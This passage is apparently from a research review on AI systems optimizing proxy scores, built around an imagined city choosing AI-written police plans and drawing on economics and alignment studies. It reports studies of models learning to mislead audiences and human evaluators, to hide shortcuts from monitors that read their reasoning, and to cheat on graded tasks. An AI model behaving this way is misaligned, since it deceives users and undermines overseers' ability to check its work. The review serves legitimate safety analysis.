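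If this is right, a simple goal gives little protection. A grader that estimates how many trees a plan will plant can have exploitable mistakes, just as a grader of public safety can. Christiano puts more emphasis on the difference between measurable and unmeasurable goals. The two views are compatible, because a measurable goal lets people catch many tricks after the fact, but they suggest different priorities. Someone convinced by the argument about graders would expect a better indicator to delay the problem at most.

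Checking a plan is usually easier than inventing one, so graders could stay ahead of proposers if both improve together. But the researchers argue that checking loses this advantage when the proposer knows how the checker works and writes the plan to get past it. AI help for the grader might change the balance, but it would face the same difficulty.

They prefer a system that pursues the end itself. It would also rely on estimates of how well its plans will work, and could be wrong. But if it found that a certain phrase made the mayor's office overrate a plan, it would have no reason to use the phrase. Nobody has a reliable way to train such a system, and a mayor who judges by results would struggle to tell it apart from one that pursues the score, as long as both produced good numbers.

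The argument is most convincing for a very capable system searching through all possible plans. Someone choosing among three research topics for next month might overrate one because of a passing mood, but the harm would be small. Bounded planning services fall between these extremes. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) warned that the patterns they found might break down with stronger models. They also did not expect their laboratory results to capture deliberate manipulation, because they thought their models were too weak for it. Christiano's recent examples of models that cheat and lie for high scores suggest that models are now capable of it.

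### A drift without any errors

Repeated choices can go wrong even if every score is exact and no service games its score. Suppose the police have ten units of staff time. They spend x units on patrols, which the city measures by their results, and y on helping victims, which it does not measure. The true value of the arrangement is √x + √y, but the city's indicator is √x. The square roots mean each extra unit of either activity helps less than the last.

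The police begin with an even split between victims and patrols, which is the best possible split. Each spring the winning plan proposes moving one more unit from victims to patrols, and the mayor approves it because the indicator will go up.

| Patrols / victims | Indicator | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 / 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 6 / 4 | 2.45 | 4.45 |
| 7 / 3 | 2.65 | 4.38 |
| 8 / 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
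| 9 / 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 / 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

The forecasts are right every year, yet after five approvals the indicator has risen by 41% and the true value has fallen by 29%. The first step lowers the true value by only about half a percent, which would hardly show up in a survey of residents. The last step accounts for nearly two thirds of the total loss, so a mayor who waited for obvious harm would see most of it arrive at once.

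The city's history might also have made the indicator look trustworthy. If the police had once spent all their time on victims and gradually added patrols, the indicator and the true value would have risen together until they were splitting their time evenly between the two. Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of failure extremal, meaning that selection pushes the measure into a range where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds.

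Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analysed a general version of this problem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. People care about several attributes of the world, but the AI system's objective includes only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs. They proved that if the system settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its objective ends up at its minimum. In the city example, this means that no time goes to victims. They note that this need not be bad in itself, because an attribute's minimum may be tolerable.

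They need two further conditions for the loss to become arbitrarily large. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough to outweigh the gains. The city meets the first condition but not the second, because time for victims cannot fall below zero and the loss stops at 1.31. If y stood for residents' trust in the police, which can turn into active hostility, it could fall much further. In their own example, a content recommendation system optimizes two of four attributes, such as ad revenue and engagement quality, and ignores the other two, content diversity and community well-being. Overall value rises at first, then levels off and eventually falls below its starting level, whichever two attributes the designers choose.

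Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe solutions. In one, the system has to leave the omitted attributes exactly as they are, so any improvement in a suitable proxy is a real improvement. The city could fix the five units for victims and let services compete only over how to use the five for patrols. But a real plan affects many things, and nobody has written a full list of them.

Alternatively, people can keep changing the proxy, at each stage rewarding whatever they would gain most from per unit of resources. In the city, that means rewarding patrols when patrols are scarce and stopping at the even split. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that such updating gives steady improvement if the system does not waste resources, change the world too quickly for people to respond, or interfere with their ability to change the proxy. If the system might waste resources, the safest policy in their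 model is to switch it off immediately.

In Christiano's scenario, too, people need foresight to repair their proxies. Here the mayor would have to know how much an hour with a victim is worth compared with an hour of patrol, and the indicator can't show that.

A proxy can also fail by rewarding a means as if it were an end. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), a system can stay at an intermediate stage that earns a small reward, or go on to the final goal, which earns a large reward once but is followed by a very long wait. Staying earns a higher average reward over time, so the system never reaches the goal. A city that gave plans a little credit for every officer in training might get plans that kept officers in training.

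### Why a fixed fee can be better than a bonus

Economists studied the same problem in human employees long before AI safety researchers did. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) opens with a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but opponents preferred a fixed wage because they expected teachers paid by scores to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which the tests did not measure.

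In their model, someone divides effort between a measured task and an unmeasured one. When it is optimal to have some of each, the best bonus for the measured task rises and falls with

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂).

B₁ and B₂ are what the employer gains from a little more measured and unmeasured work, respectively. The fraction is how much unmeasured work each extra unit of measured work displaces, which depends on the worker's costs of effort. If the displaced work is valuable enough, the expression is negative, and the employer should discourage the measured task even though it is useful. But if doing one task makes the other easier, the fraction is negative and the bonus should be larger than usual. For example, knowing the neighbourhood may help an officer both prevent crime and help victims, in which case rewarding one would encourage both.

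Holmstrom and Milgrom also give conditions under which the best bonus is zero. In their example, a homeowner wants a builder to finish on time, which is easy to measure, and to be careful and helpful, which is hard to measure. They assume the builder can move effort freely between the two, the job is worthless without any care, and the builder will do a certain amount of work even without a bonus. Any bonus for speed then draws all the effort away from care. With a fixed fee, the builder does not mind how the effort is divided and can follow the homeowner's wishes. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest this is why home remodelling contracts rarely include incentives for finishing on time, while commercial construction contracts, where buyers can specify and monitor quality, often do.

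For the city, the equivalent would be to pay AI services a fixed fee and stop scoring them by the crime count. That might remove less of the incentive than it appears to. If the city still renews contracts based on last year's count, renewal works as a bonus. Developers may also have trained the system on scores before the city bought it. In the model, the worker will gladly do some work as the employer wishes without a reward, and it is unclear whether an AI system trained to get high scores would do the same.

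Another of their results fits Drexler's services better. An employer who can divide many small tasks between two workers should give one the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and give the other the rest. A city could likewise let one service compete on measured results for patrol routes, and choose another for victim support by reading its proposals. The two services would need separate budgets, or the patrol service could improve its numbers by taking staff from victim support.

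### From the models to a real city

These results are proofs and simple arithmetic, so the open question is how well they describe real choices. The optimizer's curse needs the fewest assumptions and probably affects nearly every choice people make by comparing noisy forecasts. It is much harder to establish whether a longer search helps or hurts, because that depends on rare, enormous errors. Ten years of a city's forecasts may not include one, and the records would then look much the same whether or not such errors were possible.

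The models also represent true value as a single number, but residents disagree about what the police are for. Someone who cared only about patrols would see every step from 5/5 to 10/0 as progress. Saying that the city has drifted from its goals requires assuming that its residents would still want police time spent on victims if they understood the tradeoff.

The drift in the ten-unit example also depends on the mayor never looking at y. After the third approval, anyone who asked would learn that the time for victims had fallen from five units to two, and the city could move the staff back the following spring. The arithmetic doesn't explain why nobody would ask or why the city couldn't reverse the change.

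## What happens in experiments when AI outputs are selected by approval, sales or votes?

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) let an audience choose between AI-written sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. They then trained the AI on the winners and checked separately whether its messages were still honest.

### Winning simulated customers and voters

El and Zou used two small open models, Qwen and Llama. Each model wrote two messages for each of many real products, political candidates and news stories. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played an audience of twenty people, based on descriptions of their personalities. Each simulated person read both messages, explained what they thought and picked one. El and Zou kept the message the majority preferred and trained the model to write more like it. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict the audience's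 comments.

The indicator was how often the audience preferred a trained model's message to one from the same model before training, so 50% means the training didn't help. GPT-4o, a stronger model, measured honesty by comparing each message with the product description, biography or article it was based on, and human evaluators checked its judgments for accuracy. The table shows the results for the second version of the training.

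| Task and model | Wins against the untrained model | Misleading messages before training | Misleading messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

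Misleading messages became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. One sales pitch said a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. A post about a bombing put the death toll at 80, while the article reported at least 78. Populist rhetoric in the campaign statements also rose, from 27% to 30% for Qwen and from 23% to 25% for Llama.

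Most of these changes are small in absolute terms. In sales, they amount to three or four more misleading pitches per thousand. The paper's summary pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different versions of the training.

It is also unclear whether the false claims caused the wins. Under the simpler training, Qwen's pitches won almost exactly half of their contests, yet the share that misrepresented the product rose from 0.9% to 1.4%. Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate. One possible explanation is that audiences like concrete detail, and a model that runs out of true details sometimes invents them. If so, the harm would depend on how much true material the model has, and a better product description might prevent some of it.

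El and Zou tested one result on real people by showing them pairs of Llama's sales pitches and asking which would make them more likely to buy. The participants picked the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%, almost exactly the rate in the simulation. But nobody bought anything, so the study couldn't measure whether customers would have been happy with their purchases. The election task, which resembles Christiano's example of winning Bob's vote, similarly doesn't test whether Bob should want the candidate to win.

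### A penalty for mentioning shortcuts

Selection can also teach a model to stop revealing information. Current AI models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch shortcuts, such as passing a test without doing the task. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts accidentally applied to this written reasoning too.

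In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng (2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

These numbers follow the same pattern as plan B. Suppose that the suspicious features track shortcuts exactly, so that for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. The model would then have mentioned 89 of them at the start and 80 at the end, while the number it left unmentioned rose from 11 to 46. A developer counting mentioned shortcuts would have seen a 10% improvement, and one counting suspicious words would have seen a 61% improvement.

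In a comparable run where the penalty didn't apply to the reasoning, such words stayed about as frequent throughout, so the penalty probably caused the model to mention shortcuts less. The comparison is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the rise in shortcuts, because training for high scores can teach shortcuts without any penalty on the reasoning. Google's analysis also covers only one small run, which wasn't part of any model it released. Google's stated policy, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, is to avoid training models directly against the systems that monitor their reasoning.

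The opposite intervention, training a model to admit its shortcuts, seems to work, at least in a simple setting. In *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues first trained a model to admit when a hint had influenced its answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A. They then trained it on tasks that rewarded it for following other kinds of hints to wrong answers. Afterwards, only 6% of its responses were shortcuts that it didn't mention, compared with 88% for a model without the first step. The model still exploited the hints, but it acknowledged their influence 94% of the time. Like plan C in the imagined city, this training makes the problem easier to see, but the model would score badly on a measure of how rarely it admitted to a shortcut.

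### Best-of-n selection and human approval

These experiments build on earlier work with reward models. Because human ratings are expensive, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model in place of people in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and treated its scores as the truth. They then trained smaller reward models on those scores as proxies. In best-of-n selection, the simplest method they tried, a language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest, much as the mayor picks a plan.

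As n grew, the true score of the chosen answer rose at first and later fell. The researchers fitted this with the formula

R = d(α − βd).

R is the improvement in the true score, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The distance d measures how far selection moves the chosen answers from the model's usual ones. For large n, d² is about ln n − 1. They proposed the formula after searches of up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed its predictions for searches of up to 60,000.

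According to the formula, the true score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. But distance grows very slowly with n. If the peak came at 1,000 answers, the city would have to compare about 50 billion before the winner was no better than a random pick. On these numbers, stopping a search somewhat too late lowers the true score only slightly. Training a model on the proxy's scores also made the true score rise and then fall, though it moved the model much further from its usual answers.

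Gao and colleagues point out that independent, normally distributed errors could not have caused the fall, so the proxies must have made some other kind of error, as in the heavy-tailed or adversarial cases. More data and larger reward models improved the results. Penalizing the language model for departing from its usual answers had about the same effect as stopping the training early.

In that study, AI models did all the judging. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people would be fooled too. The researchers trained one model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. Then 35 freelancers and 10 students judged outputs from before and after the training. The judges had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and earned more when they judged correctly.

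The share of outputs that people accepted as correct rose by 9.4 and 6.0 percentage points in the two versions of the story task and by 14.3 points in programming. Actual correctness hardly changed in any of the three. In one version of the story task, when the model was wrong both before and after training, people's acceptance of its answers rose from 41% to 65%. The trained model often cherry-picked evidence from the story or invented it. In programming, a pilot study had found that evaluators usually wrote only two or three simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. The model learned to write less readable programs that passed the evaluators' tests but failed harder ones.

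*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a 2026 critique by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, found serious problems with the story task in this study, which had been perhaps the clearest evidence that training for approval makes people worse judges. The training software cut the stories so short that, for almost nine in ten questions, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer them. The reward model was never given the stories, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right.

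Chandna and colleagues reran one of the two story versions with full stories, a newer model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, with no sign that the model was gaming the reward model. They didn't repeat the human study or the programming task, where about a third of the problem descriptions had also lost text. They accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but they think the original experiment provides little evidence of how often this happens in ordinary training.

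A defender of the original study could reply that badly informed judges are realistic, since the mayor may also have to judge an argument without the facts behind it. However, when Chandna and colleagues restored the cuts and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but the gaming didn't return. A judge's ignorance may increase the reward for persuasion, but this one attempt suggests that it isn't enough to produce gaming.

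### Ways to limit the damage

If high scores become unreliable for unusual outputs, a chooser could trust those scores less. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tried this with best-of-n selection. They trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. When the network's prediction for an answer was far off, they treated the answer as unfamiliar and lowered its score. They measured success by whether the chosen answer was correct.

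| Test | Reward model alone, at its best n | Reward model alone, n = 512 | With the penalty, n = 512 | Familiarity alone, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| Harder mathematics | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| General reasoning | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the loss in school mathematics, the only subject they had trained the second network on. More surprisingly, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar answer (last column) worked better on every test than using the reward model at n = 512. On the general reasoning questions, searching over just 512 answers had made the reward model nearly useless. The decline was much faster than the 2022 formula might suggest, so a mayor choosing from a list couldn't assume that results would always worsen slowly.

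*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) generalizes this sort of caution. It replaces each score with a range of possible scores and their probabilities, then derives an adjusted score from them. This resembles Smith and Winkler's correction for noisy forecasts.

Caution about unfamiliar options would help the city reject a strange scheme with an implausibly good forecast, but the city might also reject a good new idea. Caution wouldn't stop plan B, because closing a front desk and putting a form online is very ordinary for a city.

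Another approach is to search only as widely as the data allows. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, extended the 2022 experiments by varying the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the square of the distance d. Their theory gives the same form, and it fitted their experiments closely, with up to 300,000 comparisons judged by a large reward model.

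Once K exceeds about ln M, further optimization brings no more real gain and may do harm. For best-of-n selection, K is about ln n − 1, so the number of options worth comparing grows roughly in proportion to the amount of data. But going from a thousand comparisons to a million only doubles ln M, which raises the achievable gain by about 41%.

This is manageable for chatbot answers, because another reward model can label hundreds of thousands of them. Data on plans is much scarcer. A hundred cities that each adopted one plan a year would take ten years to produce a thousand outcomes, and by then policing and the AI services would have changed. If the result carries over to plans at all, it suggests cities should be wary of services that search through a million drafts.

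Developers have also made some current models much less likely to game their scoring. In a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated at a rate of 0.8% across 25 scenarios and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 4.1%, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026). Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists much higher rates for xAI's Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%). These differences suggest that training for scores does not have to produce frequent cheating. Still, Gray Swan warns that agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day. If each opportunity were independent, a model that cheats 0.8% of the time would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities.

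An experiment at Anthropic found mixed evidence on whether the habit spreads. Researchers trained a version of Claude on the worst-designed tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026) reports that the model cheated on other graded tasks but behaved normally elsewhere, refusing, for example, to help with a terrorist plot. However, the researchers could get it to misbehave on such requests by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader visible. The result is more reassuring for someone asking a chatbot for advice than for the imagined city, where a planning service that competes for a contract always has a grader.

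### Nobody has followed the plans

There appears to be no published study in which people chose among AI-written plans or policies and researchers then checked what the adopted ones achieved. The closest is probably *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), in which participants compared three ways for AI to write AI safety policies with their input. In one, an AI interviewed the participant and wrote the policy alone. In another, the participant joined a discussion with four AI agents playing other people. The third combined an interview with a discussion among agents.

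The researchers preregistered the experiment and randomized the order of the three processes. They asked participants how satisfied they were, whether they found the process fair and which process they preferred. A process could do well on all of these measures and still produce bad policies, though they are reasonable things to want from public consultation and some are arguably ends in themselves.

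A city could run a better test without waiting decades. It could ask for two sets of plans to reduce crime, one from a service trained to win the mayor's approval and one from the same service without that training. The mayor would pick a favourite from each set, and the city would assign the two plans to different districts by lottery. After a year, a survey of victims would show whether the plan from the approval-trained service had reduced crime more or less than the other. The test would need many districts, because crime varies a lot from year to year, and it would miss any harm that took longer than a year to appear.

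The experiments so far are much shorter than Christiano's scenario, in which people wait months or years for results. El and Zou's simulated voters judged a message as soon as they had read it, and Wen's evaluators had only minutes. A longer wait could expose tricks that work only on a quick reader, but it could also reward systems that keep failures hidden. None of these studies shows which effect would be larger.

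The audiences are also narrow. A single AI model played all of El and Zou's voters, so a phrase that appealed to one of them may have appealed to most. Real customers return bad products and read reviews, and a journalist or an opponent may challenge a false campaign statement. Adding such people to the experiments might remove much of the harm, but it might also select for messages that get past them. Most of these studies can't distinguish between these outcomes because a single reward model, panel or set of simulated users does all the selecting.

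The experiments also have no effects that build up outside the model. The product descriptions stay accurate, the simulated voters keep the same tastes and the researchers can discard the trained model. In the gradual-failure scenario, this year's plans affect what people believe next year and which indicators they use in selecting the next plans. An experiment on social drift would have to let the selected outputs change the people who select them.

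The researchers could also compare each output with an answer key, a trusted reward model or the original product description, so they could tell when the indicator stopped tracking the goal. People in the scenario gradually lose such checks. The studies therefore show fairly well that selection can make an indicator stop tracking the goal, but they don't show how long a mayor without an answer key would take to notice.

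## If people approve every plan, who is deciding?

In the imagined city, no plan takes effect until the mayor signs it, and nobody disputes the mayor's right to refuse. Drexler expects people to keep the strategic choices because they will have a similar right. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) call such a right *formal authority* and distinguish it from *real authority*, which is effective control over the decision. Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over a company's board but usually have little control over what it does.

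### Signing what one cannot judge

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal has the right to decide and an agent makes proposals. They have several possible projects, which all look alike until someone studies them. With probability P, the principal learns what every project is worth, and otherwise learns nothing. The agent learns the same with probability e, and otherwise nothing. At least one project would be a disaster, so nobody picks at random.

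An informed principal picks its own preferred project, whatever the agent recommends. If only the agent is informed, the agent recommends the project it prefers, and the principal approves it because, in the model, that project is better for the principal on average than doing nothing. If the principal is informed with probability P and the agent with probability e, the agent therefore decides in (1 − P)e of cases.

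Suppose the planning service understands its plans 95% of the time, so e = 0.95. If the mayor's office understands four plans in five, P is 0.8 and the service decides in 0.2 × 0.95 = 19% of cases. If plans become so complicated that the office understands only one in ten, the service decides in 0.9 × 0.95, or about 86% of cases, even though the city's laws haven't changed and the mayor signs just as many plans.

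How much this matters depends on how far the two sides' interests overlap. Aghion and Tirole measure the overlap with α, the share of the best possible gain that the principal can expect when the agent's favourite plan goes ahead. If the best plan is worth 100 to the city, the city's average gain is 100 × [P + (1 − P)eα], before subtracting the cost of studying the plans.

| Plans the office understands | Gain if α = 0.9 | Gain if α = 0.3 |
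|---|---|---|
| 80% | 97 | 86 |
| 10% | 87 | 36 |

If the mayor's office loses most of its understanding of the plans, the city loses only a tenth of the gain when the service's interests nearly match the city's, but more than half when they match poorly. An office that no longer understands the plans would struggle to tell which kind of service it has hired.

Less checking can leave the principal better off, because agents work harder on proposals when they expect to get their way. Suppose α is 0.9 and the office checks thoroughly enough that P is 0.8. The agent sees little point in preparing, so e is only 0.5, and the city gains 89. If the office checks half the plans and e rises to 0.95, the city gains 93 and spends less on checking. Aghion and Tirole conclude that the best-organized firm in their model always gives its managers too much to supervise, because an overloaded manager can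 credibly promise not to interfere.

That argument is weaker for AI services. Software does not become less motivated when a mayor overrules it, although its developer might do less work for a client that rejects most plans. The better argument for delegating to AI is that a service may have information that the mayor's office could not reasonably obtain.

In the model, judging by results might also reduce scrutiny. If the agent earns a share of the principal's profit, the agent looks harder for good projects and the principal has less reason to check them, so real authority moves to the agent. Aghion and Tirole cite General Electric in the 1980s, where the head office ran the mature businesses through budget-based bonuses and supervised aerospace and medical equipment much more closely. Checking less makes sense when the measured profit is what the principal wants. A city that paid services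 for lowering reported crime would also feel less need to read their plans, so it would be more likely to miss the closed front desks in plan B.

An uninformed principal still has some power. Aghion and Tirole note that if one project would do harm, and the agent can prove which one, the principal can refuse to approve anything until the agent has ruled that project out. The mayor could demand proof that a plan closes no front desks. But someone has to think of the harm first, and the office has to be able to verify the proof.

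In Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal can always overrule the agent, and the agent would have to comply, but the principal has no good reason to overrule it. This differs from the loss of control in Part II of *What failure looks like*, where military leaders keep their nominal authority but might find an order ignored.

### The power to write the menu

A mayor who understands every plan can still have little control if someone else decides which plans are available. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) studied public bodies, such as school boards, that propose a budget to voters. If the voters reject it, the budget reverts to a fallback level fixed by law. The proposing body, which Romer and Rosenthal call the setter, wants to spend as much as possible.

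Suppose a voter's ideal budget is 5, the fallback is 2, and the voter cares only about how far the budget is from 5. A budget of 8 is exactly as bad as the fallback, so the voter will accept anything up to 8, and the setter proposes 8. The setter has not lied or hidden anything, but the voter is no better off than with the fallback.

The setter's power depends on the fallback. The voter would accept at most 6 if the fallback were 4, but up to 10 if it were 0. For this reason Romer and Rosenthal doubted zero-base budgeting, a reform then before Congress that would have made federal programmes justify their whole budget every few years. The threat of losing a valued programme entirely could help its agency get a larger budget.

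For the imagined city, the fallback is what the police could do without an AI plan. If the city lays off its own planners because the services do better work, the fallback gets worse, and the mayor will accept worse plans rather than have none. This doesn't require intent from any service, because selecting for low counts of reported crime will tend to produce the plan with the lowest count that the mayor would still sign.

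A longer menu doesn't help if one service writes all of it. The service can offer 8, 9 and 11, and the mayor will pick 8. If rival services write the options, each can win by moving slightly closer to 5 than the others, and competition might bring the offers down to the mayor's ideal. Romer and Rosenthal left open whether competition between setters would do this in politics. In the city, it could work only if the mayor rewards services for getting closer to 5. When the mayor chooses by forecasts of reported crime, the services compete on the forecasts and offer variants of plan B.

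The right to send plans back also gives the mayor less control than it seems to. Suppose the mayor can reject three drafts before the budget is due, but cannot write a plan. At the last draft the mayor will face the same choice between 8 and 2, so a service that predicts this can offer 8 every time. The mayor would do better if he or she could amend the plan and change the 8 to a 5, but would need to understand the plan to do this well.

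Councils can do even worse than a single mayor, because a setter can play their members off against each other. Imagine three council members who each care only about money for their own district. They have 90 to spend and currently get 30 each. A service wants the money for a project of its own, and makes three proposals in turn:

| Proposal | District 1 | District 2 | District 3 | Project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
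| Current budget | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| First | 31 | 31 | 0 | 28 |
| Second | 32 | 0 | 1 | 57 |
| Third | 0 | 1 | 2 | 87 |

Two of the three members gain at every vote, so every proposal passes. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) proved in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* that foresight doesn't protect members, even though they could reject the first proposal. In their model, a setter who can keep making proposals gets its favourite outcome from any starting point, provided that preferences meet a condition that holds for dividing money and for many other kinds of policy.

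Real politics is less tidy than the original setter model. Rosenthal (2012) wrote in *The Setter Model* that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". For instance, it assumes that the setter knows exactly what voters will accept. A school superintendent rarely knows this, but an AI service that can predict the mayor's responses well might come closer.

Lupia (1992) asked when voters who know little about a proposal can still get what they want. Credible endorsements can help them, and so can the cost of putting a proposal on the ballot, because sponsors will pay it only if they expect to gain a good deal. AI makes proposals very easy to write, so a mayor can learn little from the fact that someone wrote one.

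### How people can lose sight of their ends

In these examples, the mayor's ideal has stayed at 5. But AI planning could also displace people's goals by changing what they want, and it helps to treat that case separately.

*Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes research by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder on the *US News* rankings of American law schools. Before the rankings, schools had different missions, such as academic research or serving poor communities. Afterwards, a school that kept to an unusual mission fell in the rankings and lost donations and applicants. Most schools gave in and pursued a higher ranking, even though their administrators may have valued the same things as before.

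The rankings affected many students more deeply. Choosing a school had once made applicants think about what they wanted from a legal career. Now most seemed to want the best school, and took "best" to mean highest-ranked. Nguyen calls this *value capture*. It happens when someone whose values are rich or still forming encounters a simplified version of them, often a number, and lets that version dominate their reasoning without adapting it to their own case.

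Value capture doesn't require rewards. When the United Nations published its Human Development Index, it warned at length that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. Governments still came to care a great deal about their rank, though no concrete reward depended on it.

It can also be hard to spot. In what Nguyen calls application capture, people describe their values as before but use a metric to decide whether they are living up to them. A mayor could talk sincerely about safety but always judge whether the city had become safer by the number of reported crimes. Nguyen doesn't object to proxies that people keep under control. Someone has not been captured if they count steps for a few months, ask whether they feel healthier, and stop if they don't.

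AI systems could also change what people want without offering them any metric. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical system that can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. Bob would rate the first one at −100, but seeing it would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later one at +100. A system trained to maximize his total rating over three or more rounds will therefore show him conspiracy theories, although he would have refused at the start.

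Training the system only on Bob's original preferences avoids this, but if Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the developers recorded his preferences, the system would try to keep him one. Making the system consider only the next moment doesn't prevent unwanted influence either, because clickbait works immediately. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways to define what an AI system should aim for when preferences can change. Each either allowed influence that people would probably object to or was so cautious that it often recommended doing nothing.

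Part I of *What failure looks like* mainly describes institutions that pursue proxies while people's values stay the same. At the end, our current values are still one force among many, though a weak one. Some people, such as the misled investors, have false beliefs but still want to have an impact. The post also predicts increasingly convincing narratives about "what's important", which is the closest it comes to describing changed preferences, but it doesn't mention people coming to love the indicators.

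The gradual failure could therefore be harder to detect than Christiano suggests. Residents who still want to be safe may eventually complain that they are not, but those who have come to care about the crime count will be pleased with it.

### When a change of ends is learning

One could object that if residents really do come to want a lower count, the city is giving them what they want. People also change their minds for good reasons, as when a tutor's students come to care about the subject. Carroll and colleagues count any departure from how someone's preferences would have developed without the AI system as influence, but they agree that not all influence is bad. They also show that the mathematics alone isn't enough to determine which influence is acceptable, because changing Bob's preferences can look like a good thing when the same numbers are given a different story.

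They propose a strict test: a system is *unambiguously desirable* if the person would rate it at least as highly as having no system, under every set of preferences they might come to hold. Suppose plan C leads residents to care more about how the police treat victims. The plan is good by their old values because it reduces crime, and even better by their new ones. Now suppose plan B leads residents to expect so little from the police that they stop minding the closed front desks. They may be satisfied afterwards, but the plan fails the test because it was worse than no plan by their earlier values.

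In Bob's case, only a system that does nothing passes the test. A city would rarely find a plan that every resident would prefer under all the values they might come to hold, so the test works better as a warning sign than as a rule for approving plans. It also ignores how people changed their minds. It doesn't distinguish residents who accept the closures because they learned from a survey that hardly anyone used the desks from those who accept them because complaining never worked.

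### How well do people review AI advice?

Aghion and Tirole assume that a principal who studies a project learns exactly what it is worth. Real reviewers are less reliable. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) gives the usual terms for their mistakes, over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) and under-reliance (rejecting correct advice).

People who often overrule an AI may still be exercising little judgment. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which the AI's advice was right 75% of the time and participants overrode it in 30.5% of trials. About two thirds of those overrides were mistakes. Participants rejected 39% of the wrong advice, but also 28% of the correct advice. They responded appropriately in 64% of trials, less than the 75% they would have reached by accepting all the advice. The researchers tried four versions of the interface, which changed how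 often people followed the AI but not how well they told good advice from bad.

People deferred more in other experiments. In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) studied "cognitive surrender", or accepting an AI's answer uncritically instead of reasoning for oneself. They gave people reasoning problems designed to tempt them into a quick wrong answer (Wharton Executive Education, 2026). Some participants could consult a chatbot that the researchers had programmed to give either the correct answer or a confident wrong one.

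People working alone got about 46% of the problems right, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. Accuracy rose to 71% when the chatbot was right and fell to 31% when it was wrong. In the first experiment, people who opened the chat followed over 90% of its correct answers and about 80% of its wrong ones. Slashdot's *'Cognitive Surrender' Leads AI Users To Abandon Logical Thinking, Research Finds* reports that the 1,372 participants overruled faulty answers only 19.7% of the time.

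A mayor offered only bad plans also needs to be willing to reject them all, and AI advice may weaken that willingness. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which people with access to AI almost stopped answering "I don't know", although the advice was usually wrong. When nothing depended on their answers, they were right about a third as often as people without AI, but more confident. Paying them for accuracy made them rely on the AI less and override it more. A mayor who expects to be held responsible for a bad plan might likewise check plans more carefully.

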